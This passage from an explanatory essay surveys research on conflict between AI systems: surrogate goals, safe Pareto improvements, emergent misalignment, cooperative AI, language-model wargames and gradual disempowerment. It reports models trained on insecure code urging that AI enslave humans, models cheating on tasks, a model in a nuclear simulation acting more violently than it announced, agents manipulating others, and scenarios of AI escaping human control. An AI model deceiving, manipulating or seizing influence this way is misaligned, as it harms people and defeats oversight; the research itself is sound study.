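If both players submit this program, both programs cooperate and each player gets −1. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched gets −2 at best. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair of programs forms what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in the ordinary game, because a player who can't see the other's strategy can't make cooperation depend on it.

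Two copies of the program will defect against each other if they differ by even a single character. Clifton also notes that if two robots play by pressing buttons, reading a robot's code doesn't prove that the code controls its finger. Most of the theory available in 2020 covered only two players and a single round.

AI systems that learn from experience don't contain a short rule that a rival could read and check. For these, Clifton sketches a method in which the systems first agree on a "welfare function", a formula that combines their gains into one score. They then follow the policies that maximise the score, and each punishes the other if it deviates. Several formulas have a good claim to be fair, and they can give very different answers. Suppose two systems share a resource, and all of it would be worth 12 to the first system and 6 to the second, while failure to agree is worth 0 to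 both:

| Welfare function | What it maximises | First system's share | Gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | The product of the two gains | One half | 6 and 3 |
| Egalitarian | The smaller of the two gains | One third | 4 and 4 |
| Utilitarian | The sum of the two gains | All of it | 12 and 0 |

If the first system uses the Nash formula and the second uses the egalitarian formula, the first claims half and the second claims two thirds. Each then sees the other departing from what looks like the cooperative policy and may start to punish it, though neither meant to cheat. In 2021 Julian Stastny, Clifton and others studied such clashes between learning agents, which they called "normative disagreement".

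The choice of punishment also matters, because a more forgiving one leaves some room for error. The harshest, which game theorists call "grim trigger", responds to one defection by doing as much harm as possible from then on. In theory it supports cooperation when both sides can detect every defection with certainty. Clifton calls it extremely dangerous and notes that it did poorly in Robert Axelrod's studies of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

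### Surrogate goals

Surrogate goals are meant for cases where prevention fails and somebody carries out a threat. Baumann imagines Alice, who wants money but cares even more about staying alive, and Bob, who might threaten to kill her unless she pays. Alice changes her values so that she also cares intensely about preventing the existence of a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. Bob can now threaten to make the sphere instead of threatening to kill her. If she refuses to pay and he carries out this threat, he makes the sphere and Alice stays alive.

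People can't easily change their values like this, but a designer could give an AI such a goal from the start. Clifton works through a case in which the target of a threat sends an AI representative to deal with the threatener. Each cell below gives the outcome's value to the target, then its value to the threatener.

| The representative | Threat to the real goal | Threat to the surrogate goal | No threat |
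|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| Refuses | −10, −2 | 0, −1.9 | 0, 0 |

Without the middle column, this game has two equilibria in which neither player randomises. In one, the threatener makes a threat and the target gives in. In the other, the target would refuse, so the threatener makes no threat. If the threatener expects the first equilibrium and the target expects the second, the target refuses, the threatener carries out the threat, and they get −10 and −2.

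The representative counts a carried-out threat against the surrogate goal as −10, the same as one against the real goal, so it should give in just as often as before. The threatener prefers to threaten the surrogate because it loses 1.9 instead of 2 when it carries out that threat. If the representative gives in half the time, the target loses an average of 7.5 when the real goal is threatened and 2.5 when the surrogate is. The threatener's average gain rises only slightly, from 1.5 to 1.55.

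Surrogate goals are useful because they remove the worst outcome, but the target still loses 5 whenever it gives in. Baumann states that they do not address the resources lost to extortion or the power that extortionists gain from those resources.

The threatener's losses from carrying out threats are difficult to get right. In Clifton's example, threats against the real goal are worth making if the representative gives in more than 28.6% of the time, compared with 27.5% for threats against the surrogate, so the surrogate slightly increases the incentive for extortion. But the threatener may know things that the target doesn't, and Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, named such private information as one of two key obstacles. Baumann (2019), in *Surrogate goals and private information*, then modelled a threatener who alone knows how much it would lose by carrying out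 each kind of threat, for instance through damage to its reputation.

If making the sphere would cost some threateners more than the target expects, they will go back to threatening Alice's life. The target could prevent this by choosing a surrogate that costs much less to attack. But if carrying out the threat cost only 1, extortion would be profitable whenever the representative gave in more than one time in six. A surrogate that makes threats less profitable is also risky, because it gives threateners a reason to punish anyone who adopts one, and they would aim the punishment at the real goal. Costs can also change over time, for example if platinum becomes easier to mine.

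Baumann and Clifton describe several other difficulties:

- **Credibility.** Bob has to believe that Alice really cares about the sphere. Once she does, she has a motive to hide it, because the news might attract threats.
- **Overlap.** Bob might threaten both Alice's life and the sphere to increase the pressure. Baumann suggests making larger spheres count as worse, so that Bob can raise the stakes without threatening her life.
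- **Repetition.** An agent that now cares about its surrogate goal may want a second surrogate to protect the first, and so on. Each must be a little more attractive to threaten than the last, so the agent may give up more and more.
- **Other people.** A threat to Alice's life also frightens her relatives. If each of them adopts an unrelated surrogate, a single sphere puts pressure on only one person, and Bob may prefer the original threat. Baumann would like similar goals to have similar surrogates, but doesn't know how a large number of agents could coordinate on this.

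Researchers have since tried to build surrogate goals into agents based on language models, using prompts, further training and extra software around the model. They wanted the agent to react to a threat to burn money as it would to an ordinary threat. This task is much narrower than changing an AI's values, and easier to test.

### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld later formalized the more general idea of safe Pareto improvements with the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer. They are "safe" because they leave nobody worse off, whatever strategies the agents started with. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Fellows' Spotlight* describes a version in which the players move to a new game that is strategically equivalent to the old one but has better payoffs.

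Suppose two AIs make clashing demands in one negotiation out of ten, and each loses 50 in the resulting fight. Their owners could replace the fight with a contest in which each side loses 5, and tell the AIs to negotiate as if they would still lose 50. The AIs then make the same demands and clash just as often, but each side's average loss per negotiation falls from 5 to 0.5. The owners don't have to agree on a fair split, as they would with Clifton's welfare functions, or even on how the AIs are likely to play. The trusted war simulation, by contrast, requires agreement on the odds.

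Each party still has to want the change. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) examines when agents would want it, if they hold probabilistic beliefs about each other and submit programs that can read each other's code. A program that can renegotiate follows its original plan unless the plan leads to conflict. It then proposes an outcome that both sides would prefer, and accepts that outcome if the other program makes a matching proposal. The paper finds conditions on the agents' beliefs under which each would choose to renegotiate. The result is encouraging, though it assumes a good deal about what agents believe and can verify.

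The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page lists a 2026 post on three reasons why an agent might still opt out. First, an agent that expects conflict to do little damage may demand more, much as an insured driver may take more risks, so others may refuse to take part. Second, an agent's willingness to participate may affect how aggressive it seems to the others. Third, there may be several possible improvements, with each side preferring a different one. The sides would then face a smaller version of the original dispute, this time over how to share a gain.

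### Doubts about a single power, and about the research

Clifton calls a unipolar outcome, in which one actor dominates, "prima facie preferable" for avoiding conflict, but is confident of the benefit only "after that actor has achieved dominance". The period before then could be very dangerous. The declining country in the earlier example attacks because it expects to be weaker later. A state that expects a rival's AI to make that rival dominant is in the same position, and has even more to lose by waiting.

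Even if scholars agreed on the safest distribution of power, policies to concentrate or spread AI capabilities might feed an arms race. The preference for concentrated power is also based only on the risk of conflict, and a dominant AI with the wrong goals could still cause the kinds of suffering that Gloor worried about.

Clifton has similar doubts about the research, because a better understanding of credible commitment might make threats more likely and more effective. Societies already restrict some commitments. For example, the law typically doesn't let a blackmailer arrange to go to prison for failing to carry out a threat, though this would make the threat much more convincing. A general technology for commitment might have no such limits. Clifton also mentions the argument that Cold War strategists did harm by naively applying idealised models of rationality.

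These warnings are a reason to favour some parts of the agenda over others. Research on how to make binding commitments of any kind is useful to extortionists as well as peacemakers. Safe Pareto improvements look safer because they don't by themselves raise anyone's demands. But the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) shows that CLR was still studying when attempts to promote them might backfire.

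### From bargaining to malicious personas

CLR planned to spend most of its research effort in 2025 on experiments with language models. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *2025 Plans* page explains that many promising technical ways to reduce s-risks depend on AI companies, government safety institutes and the wider AI safety community. CLR wanted to build expertise that these groups would value, and to become known as a leader in one subject. It considered three:

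- how models develop personas, or stable patterns of character and preference
- how models behave in long interactions with each other, including negotiations
- how to get useful strategic research out of AI assistants

It chose personas, although the second subject was closer to Clifton's agenda. In *Summer Update 2025*, Taylor (2025) wrote that this work built on an earlier CLR agenda on measurement. The change was partly a judgement about influence, since AI companies can apply a training method straight away, while a theorem about rational bargainers does little good if nobody at those companies uses it.

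The best-known result came from a collaboration that included CLR's Niels Warncke. Jan Betley and others trained language models to write insecure code without telling the user about the flaws. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, for example by giving malicious advice and declaring that AI should enslave humans. The researchers called this "emergent misalignment" and saw it in as many as 50% of cases. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. This suggests that the models learned something about the motive behind the code, and not just the habit of writing it.

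The Center on Long-Term Risk also lists a case study in which the training examples expressed unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture but contained nothing harmful. After this training, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers to an average of 15.9% of the questions from the original experiment.

Researchers at the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) also developed a partial remedy, "inoculation prompting". During training, they add an instruction that asks for the unwanted trait, then remove it afterwards. In one test, all the training answers were in Spanish and in capital letters. With the added instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model learned to use capitals but kept answering in English. According to CLR, follow-up work at Anthropic found the method effective against misalignment that arises when models learn to cheat on their tasks.

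This research bears on conflict because spite can make threats credible. In Clifton's table, a threatener that carries out its threat loses 2 and the target loses 10. Suppose the threatener is spiteful and gains 0.3 for every unit the target loses. Carrying out the threat is now worth 3 − 2 = 1, so the threatener would do it without any commitment, and the target can't hope that it is bluffing. A surrogate goal might not help, because a spiteful agent wants to hurt what the target really cares about. In 2025 CLR was investigating whether training on zero-sum games makes models spiteful, but it had not yet published the results.

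By mid-2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) had decided to narrow the work further, to malevolent personas. It lists spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness as the traits it studies. This is a shift from the danger described in the 2020 agenda, where agents that don't want to hurt anybody might still do so because they can't reach or keep an agreement.

Safe Pareto improvements are the main surviving part of Clifton's programme, and CLR now worries that early decisions in AI development could rule them out. A company might forbid its AI to change its values without human approval. That is a sensible precaution, but it would also stop the AI from adopting a surrogate goal in an emergency when it could not reach a human. After a workshop in February 2026, CLR began to test whether current models would agree to commitments that unwisely rule out such options.

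Sceptics ask why an AI powerful enough to start a catastrophic conflict wouldn't discover these methods on its own. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) agrees that it probably would, but worries that AIs or their owners might make an irreversible commitment before that happens, and that a conflict between them could be very destructive. That is a reasonable argument for some work, though how much depends on a probability that nobody has estimated well. The current effort is small. CLR reported in summer 2026 that a lack of staff was holding back progress, and it ran a four-week online course that August to find more people.

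## The cooperative AI view: machines lack the skills of cooperation

Clifton's agenda deals with AI systems that may bargain very well and still end up in conflict. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) starts from the more basic problem that AI researchers have mostly tried to make individual machines more intelligent. They have paid less attention to "social intelligence", the ability of groups to cooperate in solving the problems they face.

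The most famous successes of AI before 2020 were in games such as chess, Go, StarCraft and two-player poker. These games are zero-sum, so whatever one player gains, the other loses. They suit researchers because the mathematics is easier. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy is guaranteed a minimum result, whatever the opponent does. But an AI that plays only such games has no chance to cooperate.

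Pure conflict is unusual outside the laboratory. If two players have two choices each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and in the great majority the players have some interest in common. Adding a third player usually makes cooperation possible even in a game of pure conflict, because two of the players can gain by joining forces.

Dafoe and colleagues used keywords to sort the papers researchers cite by the type of game they study. In machine learning and reinforcement learning, about 10–15% of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on games of pure conflict, compared with 2% in economics and 4% in other multi-agent research. Keywords are a crude guide, and even in machine learning most of the citations went to other kinds of work, so this is evidence that machine learning focuses on pure conflict more than the other fields do, not that it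 neglects cooperation entirely.

They also had a reason to hurry, because cooperation depends on vocabularies, norms and technical protocols that are hard to change once everybody uses them. If companies release AI systems with poor conventions for dealing with each other, society may be stuck with those conventions.

### Four capabilities

The paper sorts the skills of cooperation into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions, and illustrates all four with self-driving cars.

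A self-driving car needs understanding to predict what others on the road will do. It has to judge whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it, and whether the driver alongside urgently wants to cross several lanes. A small game shows how a lack of understanding can do harm. Two researchers each choose between topics C and D. One wants to work on C whatever happens. The other is happy with either topic as long as they work together. With the payoffs in the paper, the flexible researcher should choose C only if they think the colleague is more than about 52% likely to choose it too. The colleague is certain to choose C, but a flexible researcher who doesn't know this may pick D, which leaves both worse off than if they had worked together.

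Communication can solve such problems when people want the same thing. A self-driving car should be able to recognise a police officer's wave, warn the cars behind it about debris, and explain that it is blocking a car park because somebody is about to pull out. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who announces "stag" and is believed does best to hunt stag, because the other hunter will too. Talk is less useful in Chicken. If one driver announces that she will drive straight on, the other may pretend not to have heard.

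Commitment matters when talk isn't enough. Suppose car A wants to cross several lanes of heavy traffic. Car B would make room, but only if A promises to keep moving rather than stay in B's lane. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a useful promise is conditional, like the one built into Tennenholtz's programs. If one player promised to cooperate unconditionally, the other would have a reason to defect. Conditional promises are powerful but harder to make. One real example is an agreement among American states to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote once enough states have joined.

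Institutions are the norms, rules and organisations that make the other three easier. For cars, they might include congestion charges, or a navigation app that spreads traffic over different routes so that everyone gets home sooner and nobody has a reason to ignore its advice. An institution can also change the game people are playing. When the Prisoner's Dilemma repeats, players can answer defection with defection, which makes cooperation worthwhile. Fearon, whose work on the causes of war Clifton used, has conjectured that designing institutions is the harder and more important part of cooperation.

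Dafoe and colleagues apply the same four headings to pandemics. Governments have to agree on how to divide the costs fairly, report outbreaks honestly, keep their promises to share supplies in a crisis, and build international bodies that can manage all this. The paper mostly surveys existing research and contains little evidence that progress on self-driving cars would carry over to governments. Dafoe and colleagues say such global problems illustrate the stakes, and they don't expect the field to start with them.

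### Joint welfare

Cooperative AI research aims to improve agents' joint welfare and takes their preferences as given. Aligning a machine's goals with its owner's is a "vertical" problem, because one party has authority over the other. Cooperative AI mainly addresses "horizontal" problems, which involve several parties whose wishes all count. For example, a self-driving car that follows its owner's instructions perfectly still has to share the road with cars that follow other people's.

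Clifton would agree with that, but he cares most about failures that could be catastrophic. Joint welfare covers everything from scheduling a meeting to preventing nuclear war, so a change that improves it overall can still make catastrophe more likely. Suppose better commitment skills gain each of two parties an extra 1 point in each of 1,000 ordinary deals, but raise the chance of a fight in which each loses 10,000 points from 1% to 5%. Each party gains 1,000 points from the deals and loses an average of 400 from the added risk, so joint welfare rises even though a ruinous fight is five times as likely.

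FRI's founders would have had a further reservation, since joint welfare gives no special weight to suffering and doesn't count the welfare of those left out of the deal. The broader aim is easier to study, though, because ordinary failures of cooperation happen all the time. Researchers can measure these failures and test whether a remedy works, which they can't do with catastrophic wars between AI systems.

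### Learning to share or to fight

In the games described so far, a player cooperates by making a single choice. Real cooperation takes many small actions that have to be learned. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues at DeepMind studied this with two simple video games. Two of them, Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel, later co-wrote the 2020 paper.

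Researchers take one set of learned strategies that count as cooperative and another that count as defecting, have them play each other many times, and average the total rewards to get the four payoffs R, S, T and P. If these payoffs meet the four conditions for a social dilemma, the video game is a "sequential social dilemma".

In the game Gathering, two players collect apples, each worth 1 point, which grow back after a delay. Players can also fire a beam, and two hits remove the rival from the game for a while. Hitting the rival earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. The agents learned by trial and error over 40 million steps, and each treated the other as part of its surroundings. They learned to fire often when apples were scarce or when a removed player stayed out for a long time. When apples were plentiful, they mostly left each other alone.

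In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, and the reward is larger if both are within that distance. The agents hunted together more when this bonus or the distance was larger. Some pairs found each other first and then went hunting. In other pairs, one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

Both games can produce the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so the theory of single choices would treat them as the same. But when Leibo and colleagues gave the agents larger neural networks, the agents became more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. This is probably because the harder behaviour needs the larger network, and the harder behaviour is shooting a moving rival rather than picking apples in Gathering, and hunting together rather than alone in Wolfpack.

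This result bears on whether more intelligent machines will be more cooperative. It suggests that greater ability helps with whichever behaviour is more difficult, and in some situations that is fighting. Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more readily in both games, although the theory of repeated games usually treats patience as good for cooperation. However, the agents were very simple. Their networks had only two hidden layers, with 32 units each by default, and they didn't reason about what the other was thinking. Leibo and colleagues suggest that the experiments apply to cooperation that comes from habit rather than deliberation.

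### Would better skills do good?

If ability can serve either side, teaching machines to cooperate is not obviously a good idea. Dafoe and colleagues hypothesize that large gains in cooperative competence are usually beneficial overall, provided that many parties share in them, and they offer three arguments for this.

One is that cooperation, by definition, benefits those who cooperate. Harm to outsiders is a side effect, and if almost everyone becomes better at cooperating, the direct benefits will often be larger than that harm. They admit that this depends on the circumstances.

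Another is that gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out. If two chess players both take lessons, neither gets much of an advantage, while two people who both become better at cooperating can achieve more together. They think coercive gains cancel out most when coercion only moves wealth from one party to another. But they believe destructive abilities often cancel out too, through deterrence, and point out that nuclear weapons have not led to more destruction.

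The comparison with chess is weak for commitment, because improvements on both sides don't cancel out. If two drivers playing chicken both get better at throwing away their steering wheels, they crash more often. Kokotajlo's commitment races are dangerous because both sides are good at making commitments.

Their remaining argument is that, historically, larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than small parasitic or quarrelsome ones. Single cells joined to form animals, and tribes grew into cities and then states. But Dafoe and colleagues also write that competition between groups plausibly drove these changes. History may therefore show that people learned to cooperate within groups partly by fighting other groups, which is a discouraging model for powerful AI systems.

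Proponents of cooperative AI raise the main objection themselves: the same skills serve coercion. Understanding people also means knowing their weaknesses. An agent that learns to send messages others believe can also deceive them, and one that can make credible promises can also make credible threats. It may not even be possible to remove coercion from cooperation, because a contract works partly by exposing those who sign it to punishment if they break it.

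They reply that researchers could concentrate on skills that help cooperation more than coercion. A channel for cheap talk is fairly safe, because anyone who finds it harmful can ignore it. Legal contracts, which need the consent of everyone they bind, look safer than commitments that one party can make alone. Trusted mediators and tamper-proof recordings make honesty easier without making lies more convincing. They also want tests of how readily an AI system resorts to coercion.

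This is a sensible reply, and it rules out some of the research that Clifton worried about. But the hypothesis still depends on whether developers will teach the safer skills and leave out the others, which they may not be able to do. Dafoe and colleagues suspect that strong competition between groups is a good way to train cooperative skills, but it would also train the less safe ones.

### Language models in social dilemmas

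When the 2020 paper appeared, most experiments used agents like Leibo's. Researchers have since put language models into the same kinds of game. Many of these models cooperate a great deal, but they are less good at telling when they should.

In studies of the Prisoner's Dilemma, people cooperate about 20% to 50% of the time. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) compared twelve models with such results and found that each either cooperated far more than people or didn't cooperate at all. When people play a game in which everyone can pay into a common fund, their contributions typically fall over time, as generous players notice that others are giving less. Only one of the twelve models showed this decline. A simple learning rule from 1995 cooperated in 42% of rounds of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, closer to human behaviour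 than any of the language models.

Being unlike people isn't necessarily a fault. A clearer sign of missing skill comes from a game that psychologists use to study climate change. The players have to pay enough into a common fund to reach a target, and if they miss it they risk losing the money they kept. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) varied this risk for five language models. Most models paid roughly their fair share at every level of risk, even when there was no risk and the payment achieved nothing. This looks like a habit of contributing, which will serve an agent well or badly depending on the situation.

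How often a model cooperates also depends on who made it. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026), four frontier models from Anthropic cooperated between 69% and 71.5% of the time, while OpenAI's two newest small models cooperated between 1.5% and 6.3% of the time. That comparison is between large and small models, but across the whole dataset the developer explained more of the variation than size, reasoning ability or generation did. Models that cooperated in the Prisoner's Dilemma did not make gentler demands when they bargained. This complicates any hypothesis about general "cooperative competence", because a model can be good at one part of it and unremarkable at another.

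Small changes in the set-up can alter the results as well. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how much of the game's history the models could see. When OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B answered without reasoning first, it cooperated 99% of the time with one round of history and 25% of the time with eighty. Google's Gemma-3-12B and two Llama models from Meta cooperated almost every time, however much history they saw. These figures are averages of three runs, and GPT-OSS-20B's results at forty rounds varied widely between runs.

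A model that always cooperates gives a selfish partner no reason to cooperate in return. Tit-for-tat did well in Axelrod's tournaments because it started by cooperating, punished defection and then forgave. The experiments measure how often models cooperate, not whether they can get others to cooperate.

### A nuclear crisis

The stakes in these games are a few points. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

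On every turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's action. Each then announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which didn't have to match the announcement. The choices ranged from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to an all-out nuclear attack. The models were given descriptions of these options but no numbers. Occasionally the program replaced an action with a more violent one, to represent an accident, and told only the side that had made the move.

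Twelve of the games had a deadline and nine did not. This made a great difference to who won, as the results against other models show:

| Model | Won without a deadline | Won with a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | in 86% of games |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | in 64% of games |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | in 79% of games |

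At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because accidents escalated lesser attacks by GPT-5.2. No model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. After a nuclear threat or strike, the opponent backed down only a quarter of the time.

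The models showed understanding, often predicting their opponents well and describing them accurately. Claude used this skill for coercion. At low levels of violence, its actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, which built trust. Once the crisis became more serious, it usually acted more violently than it had announced. GPT-5.2 was predictably restrained when there was no deadline, and its opponents took advantage of this. When it faced defeat at a deadline, it struck opponents who had learned to expect restraint. These cases illustrate well the objection that Dafoe and colleagues raised in 2020.

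The games between identical models are also hard to reconcile with the idea that coercive skills cancel out. Claude had a reputation for carrying out its threats, and when it played itself, the two sides reached the nuclear level by turn 4 and finished the game by turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2, which also believed each other, played for 40 turns without either going beyond nuclear signalling. The models' inclinations seem to have mattered more than how well they understood each other, although one game per model is very little evidence.

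The fictional states and dramatic prompts are another reason for caution. In one scenario, a rising power was told that its opportunity might not come again. Deadlines came with particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of the story. Every game also ended with a winner and a loser, which makes the contest close to zero-sum. Nobody can cooperate in a zero-sum game, so the models' refusal to make concessions may partly reflect the rules. A version in which both sides lose heavily from any nuclear exchange would be a better test of cooperation.

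Payne also mentions that the human record is short. Nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years, and the great-power crises we can study are those that ended without anyone using them. He is writing about the taboo on nuclear weapons, but the same point weakens the claim by Dafoe and colleagues that deterrence has made destructive abilities cancel out.

### From missing skills to ways of failing

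By 2025, researchers were paying more attention to how groups of AI agents go wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes three kinds of failure. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to achieve it. In conflict, agents with different goals miss an outcome that would have been better for some and worse for none. In collusion, agents cooperate when they shouldn't, for example by keeping prices high.

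They demonstrate miscoordination with another driving example. They trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on American rules, under which drivers move right to let an ambulance through, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. The pair failed to clear the road in 31 of 40 simulations, while two copies without this training failed in only 2. Both trained models were competent by their own rules, and neither had anything to gain from blocking the ambulance.

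Such failures should become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating. Conflict and collusion might get worse, because they come from the agents' incentives, which more capable agents can act on more effectively. On conflict, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* cites a test by Piatti and others in which groups of language models shared fishing grounds, pastures and a limit on pollution. Even the most advanced of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing only 54% of the time.

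The report then lists seven factors that can lead to any of these failures:

- information asymmetries, when agents know different things and may have reason to hide them
- network effects, when a small error or change spreads through a large group
- selection pressures, when training or the market favours harmful traits
- destabilising dynamics, when agents react to each other in a dangerous loop
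- problems of commitment and trust, when agents can't rely on promises or can make threats too easily
- emergent agency, when a group has abilities or goals that none of its members has
- multi-agent security, when having many agents creates new openings for attackers

In a small experiment on network effects, the researchers had a language model repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles. At first, a model could answer about 96% of factual questions correctly from the text. By the eighth rewrite, it could answer fewer than 60%, though no single rewrite had lost much information. Their example of destabilising dynamics is the crash of 6 May 2010, when the American stock market lost about a trillion dollars in 15 minutes. Later studies concluded that automated traders hadn't caused the crash but had made it worse.

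The 2020 paper is about which abilities agents need in order to cooperate, and it covers the harm those abilities could do in one section near the end. The 2025 report is about the harm throughout. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that it contains almost nothing about the benefits of having many AI agents. The report draws on the study of complex systems and computer security as well as game theory, and it covers governance and ethics. It also treats cooperation itself as a possible problem. It includes Clifton's worries about threats and rash commitments, but only as one of seven factors.

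### Selection pressures

Selection pressures determine which traits survive and spread. Training is one, since it adjusts a model towards whatever scores well. Others begin after release, when developers, customers and regulators decide which models to copy and which to drop. Because developers can copy and rewrite software at will, AI agents can change much faster than living things.

Competition may favour traits such as deceit, aggression and spite. Whether it does depends largely on how developers score agents in training. Suppose an agent can give up 1 point to make its rival lose 3. It has fewer points afterwards, but it gains 2 relative to the rival. Agents rewarded for their own points will learn not to do this, while agents rewarded for beating others will learn to do it whenever they can. CLR's research on spiteful models is about the same danger.

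Models can also learn bad habits from human writing. People are often vengeful, tend to think one side's gain must be the other's loss, and judge fairness in their own favour. Competing with each other also makes agents better at exploiting weaknesses. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes an experiment in which an agent learned to use a shared communication channel to manipulate the others.

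Vallinder and Hughes tested selection directly in 2024. They had language models play a repeated social dilemma over several generations, and later agents could inherit the strategies of successful earlier ones. Groups of Claude agents kept cooperating about 80–90% of the time. Groups of GPT-4 agents began at around 70% and declined, and Gemini groups were often below 60%. The Claude result is mildly hopeful because it suggests that a developer can make a model whose cooperation survives some competition. But all the agents in a group came from the same model, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen to Claude agents among less cooperative ones.

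Hammond and colleagues want developers to train agents in situations where cooperation benefits them, starting with easy ones, and to test them with many kinds of partner. Tests could include traps that lead an agent to believe nobody is watching and then give it a chance to cheat. The researchers also want to know whether rewarding agents for doing better than others makes them more prone to conflict, and whether any such effect persists through later training. These questions were largely unanswered in early 2025.

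Even good training in cooperation might not be enough. If customers prefer the agent that drives the hardest bargain, developers have a reason to copy it and drop the gentler ones. A company that taught its models to cooperate would then lose business to one that didn't, unless cooperation was also profitable.

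## The structural view: people can lose influence without any conflict

On the structural view, ordinary competition could remove the economy, culture and the state from human control even if no AI system ever attacks, threatens or plots against anyone. Customers who choose the AI agent that drives the hardest bargain mean no harm, and neither do the developers who copy it. A company lets software make more of its decisions because its rivals have done so, and a government does the same because it fears falling behind. Each of these choices may be sensible, but together they could leave people with little say in what happens to them.

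### Three earlier versions

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described one version in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is good at reaching goals that people can measure quickly, because it can try many strategies and keep whichever scores best. It is much less useful when goals are hard to measure. A system can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether he should. Institutions would therefore get steadily better at pursuing stand-ins for what people want. Police forces would reduce complaints, eventually by suppressing them. Investors would own shares in increasingly profitable companies, while their advisers manipulated them into thinking their money was changing the world.

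For a while people could correct each stand-in as it failed, but in time the corrections would become too complicated for unaided humans to design. Christiano doubts there would be a moment when everyone agreed things had gone wrong, partly because people really would be getting richer. He calls this "going out with a whimper". The other half of his post describes a "bang", in which AI systems that seek influence behave well until some crisis makes recovery impossible. He thought these would be the main problems if researchers failed at "intent alignment", getting an AI to try to do what its operator wants. Later writers mostly dropped that condition, and much of the argument has been about whether they were right to drop it.

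Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, focus on trade. They imagine autonomous corporations that outcompete human institutions, first in fields such as finance and logistics and perhaps later in mining and forestry. If these corporations could sustain and expand an economy without people, people would have nothing to offer them and so no leverage over them. The economy's waste and resource use would then endanger human life by default, unless the corporations agreed among themselves to provide something like welfare and environmental protection. Nobody in particular would have decided to build this economy, so nobody would be responsible for making it safe. Critch and Krueger trace the idea to a 1951 lecture by Alan Turing, and they present it as an outcome to avoid, not as a forecast.

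A year later Critch turned the idea into a story in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). Software that assists managers becomes good enough to replace them, and companies that don't use it fall behind. The most automated companies trade more and more with each other until they form a "production web" that needs no input from outside. Workers leave with generous retirement packages and everyone enjoys cheap goods, so it is hard to prove in court that the companies harmed anyone. By the time people realise that the companies' aims are incompatible with human survival, people depend on the companies too much to shut them down. Resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water, gradually run out.

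Critch then retells the story with different details. In one version engineers lose their jobs before managers do, and in another the banks automate themselves instead of losing the companies' business. Each version ends the same way. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning one that tends towards the same result whoever carries out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If somebody stops to look in a shop window, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat elsewhere than to persuade one member to stay away. Similarly, aligning or closing a single company might achieve little while the pressure to produce remains.

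One admiring reader of the post objected that Critch assumes companies always make the most efficient change available. Big companies can stay inefficient for a long time, and customers may rebel. How much this matters depends on how much keeping people in charge slows a company's growth. Suppose two firms start out the same size. One automates all its decisions and grows by 10% a year, while the other keeps human managers and grows by 9%. After 76 years, the second firm will be half the size of the first. If human managers hold its growth down to 5%, that takes only 15 years. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth, though waiting for human decisions presumably slows a firm's relative growth more as the machines get faster.

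### Why economies, cultures and states have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) gave the idea its present name and its fullest argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. A version later appeared in the proceedings of ICML, a leading machine learning conference, as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Kulveit and colleagues apply the word "alignment" to whole societies as well as to AI systems, meaning how far a system gives people what they want. Modern economies, cultures and states do fairly well by that standard, and they argue that this is largely because these systems can't run without people.

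People keep such systems aligned in two ways. Explicit controls are deliberate actions, such as voting or boycotting a company. Implicit controls exist because the system needs people's work and consent. Kulveit and colleagues think the implicit controls matter more and are easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without them.

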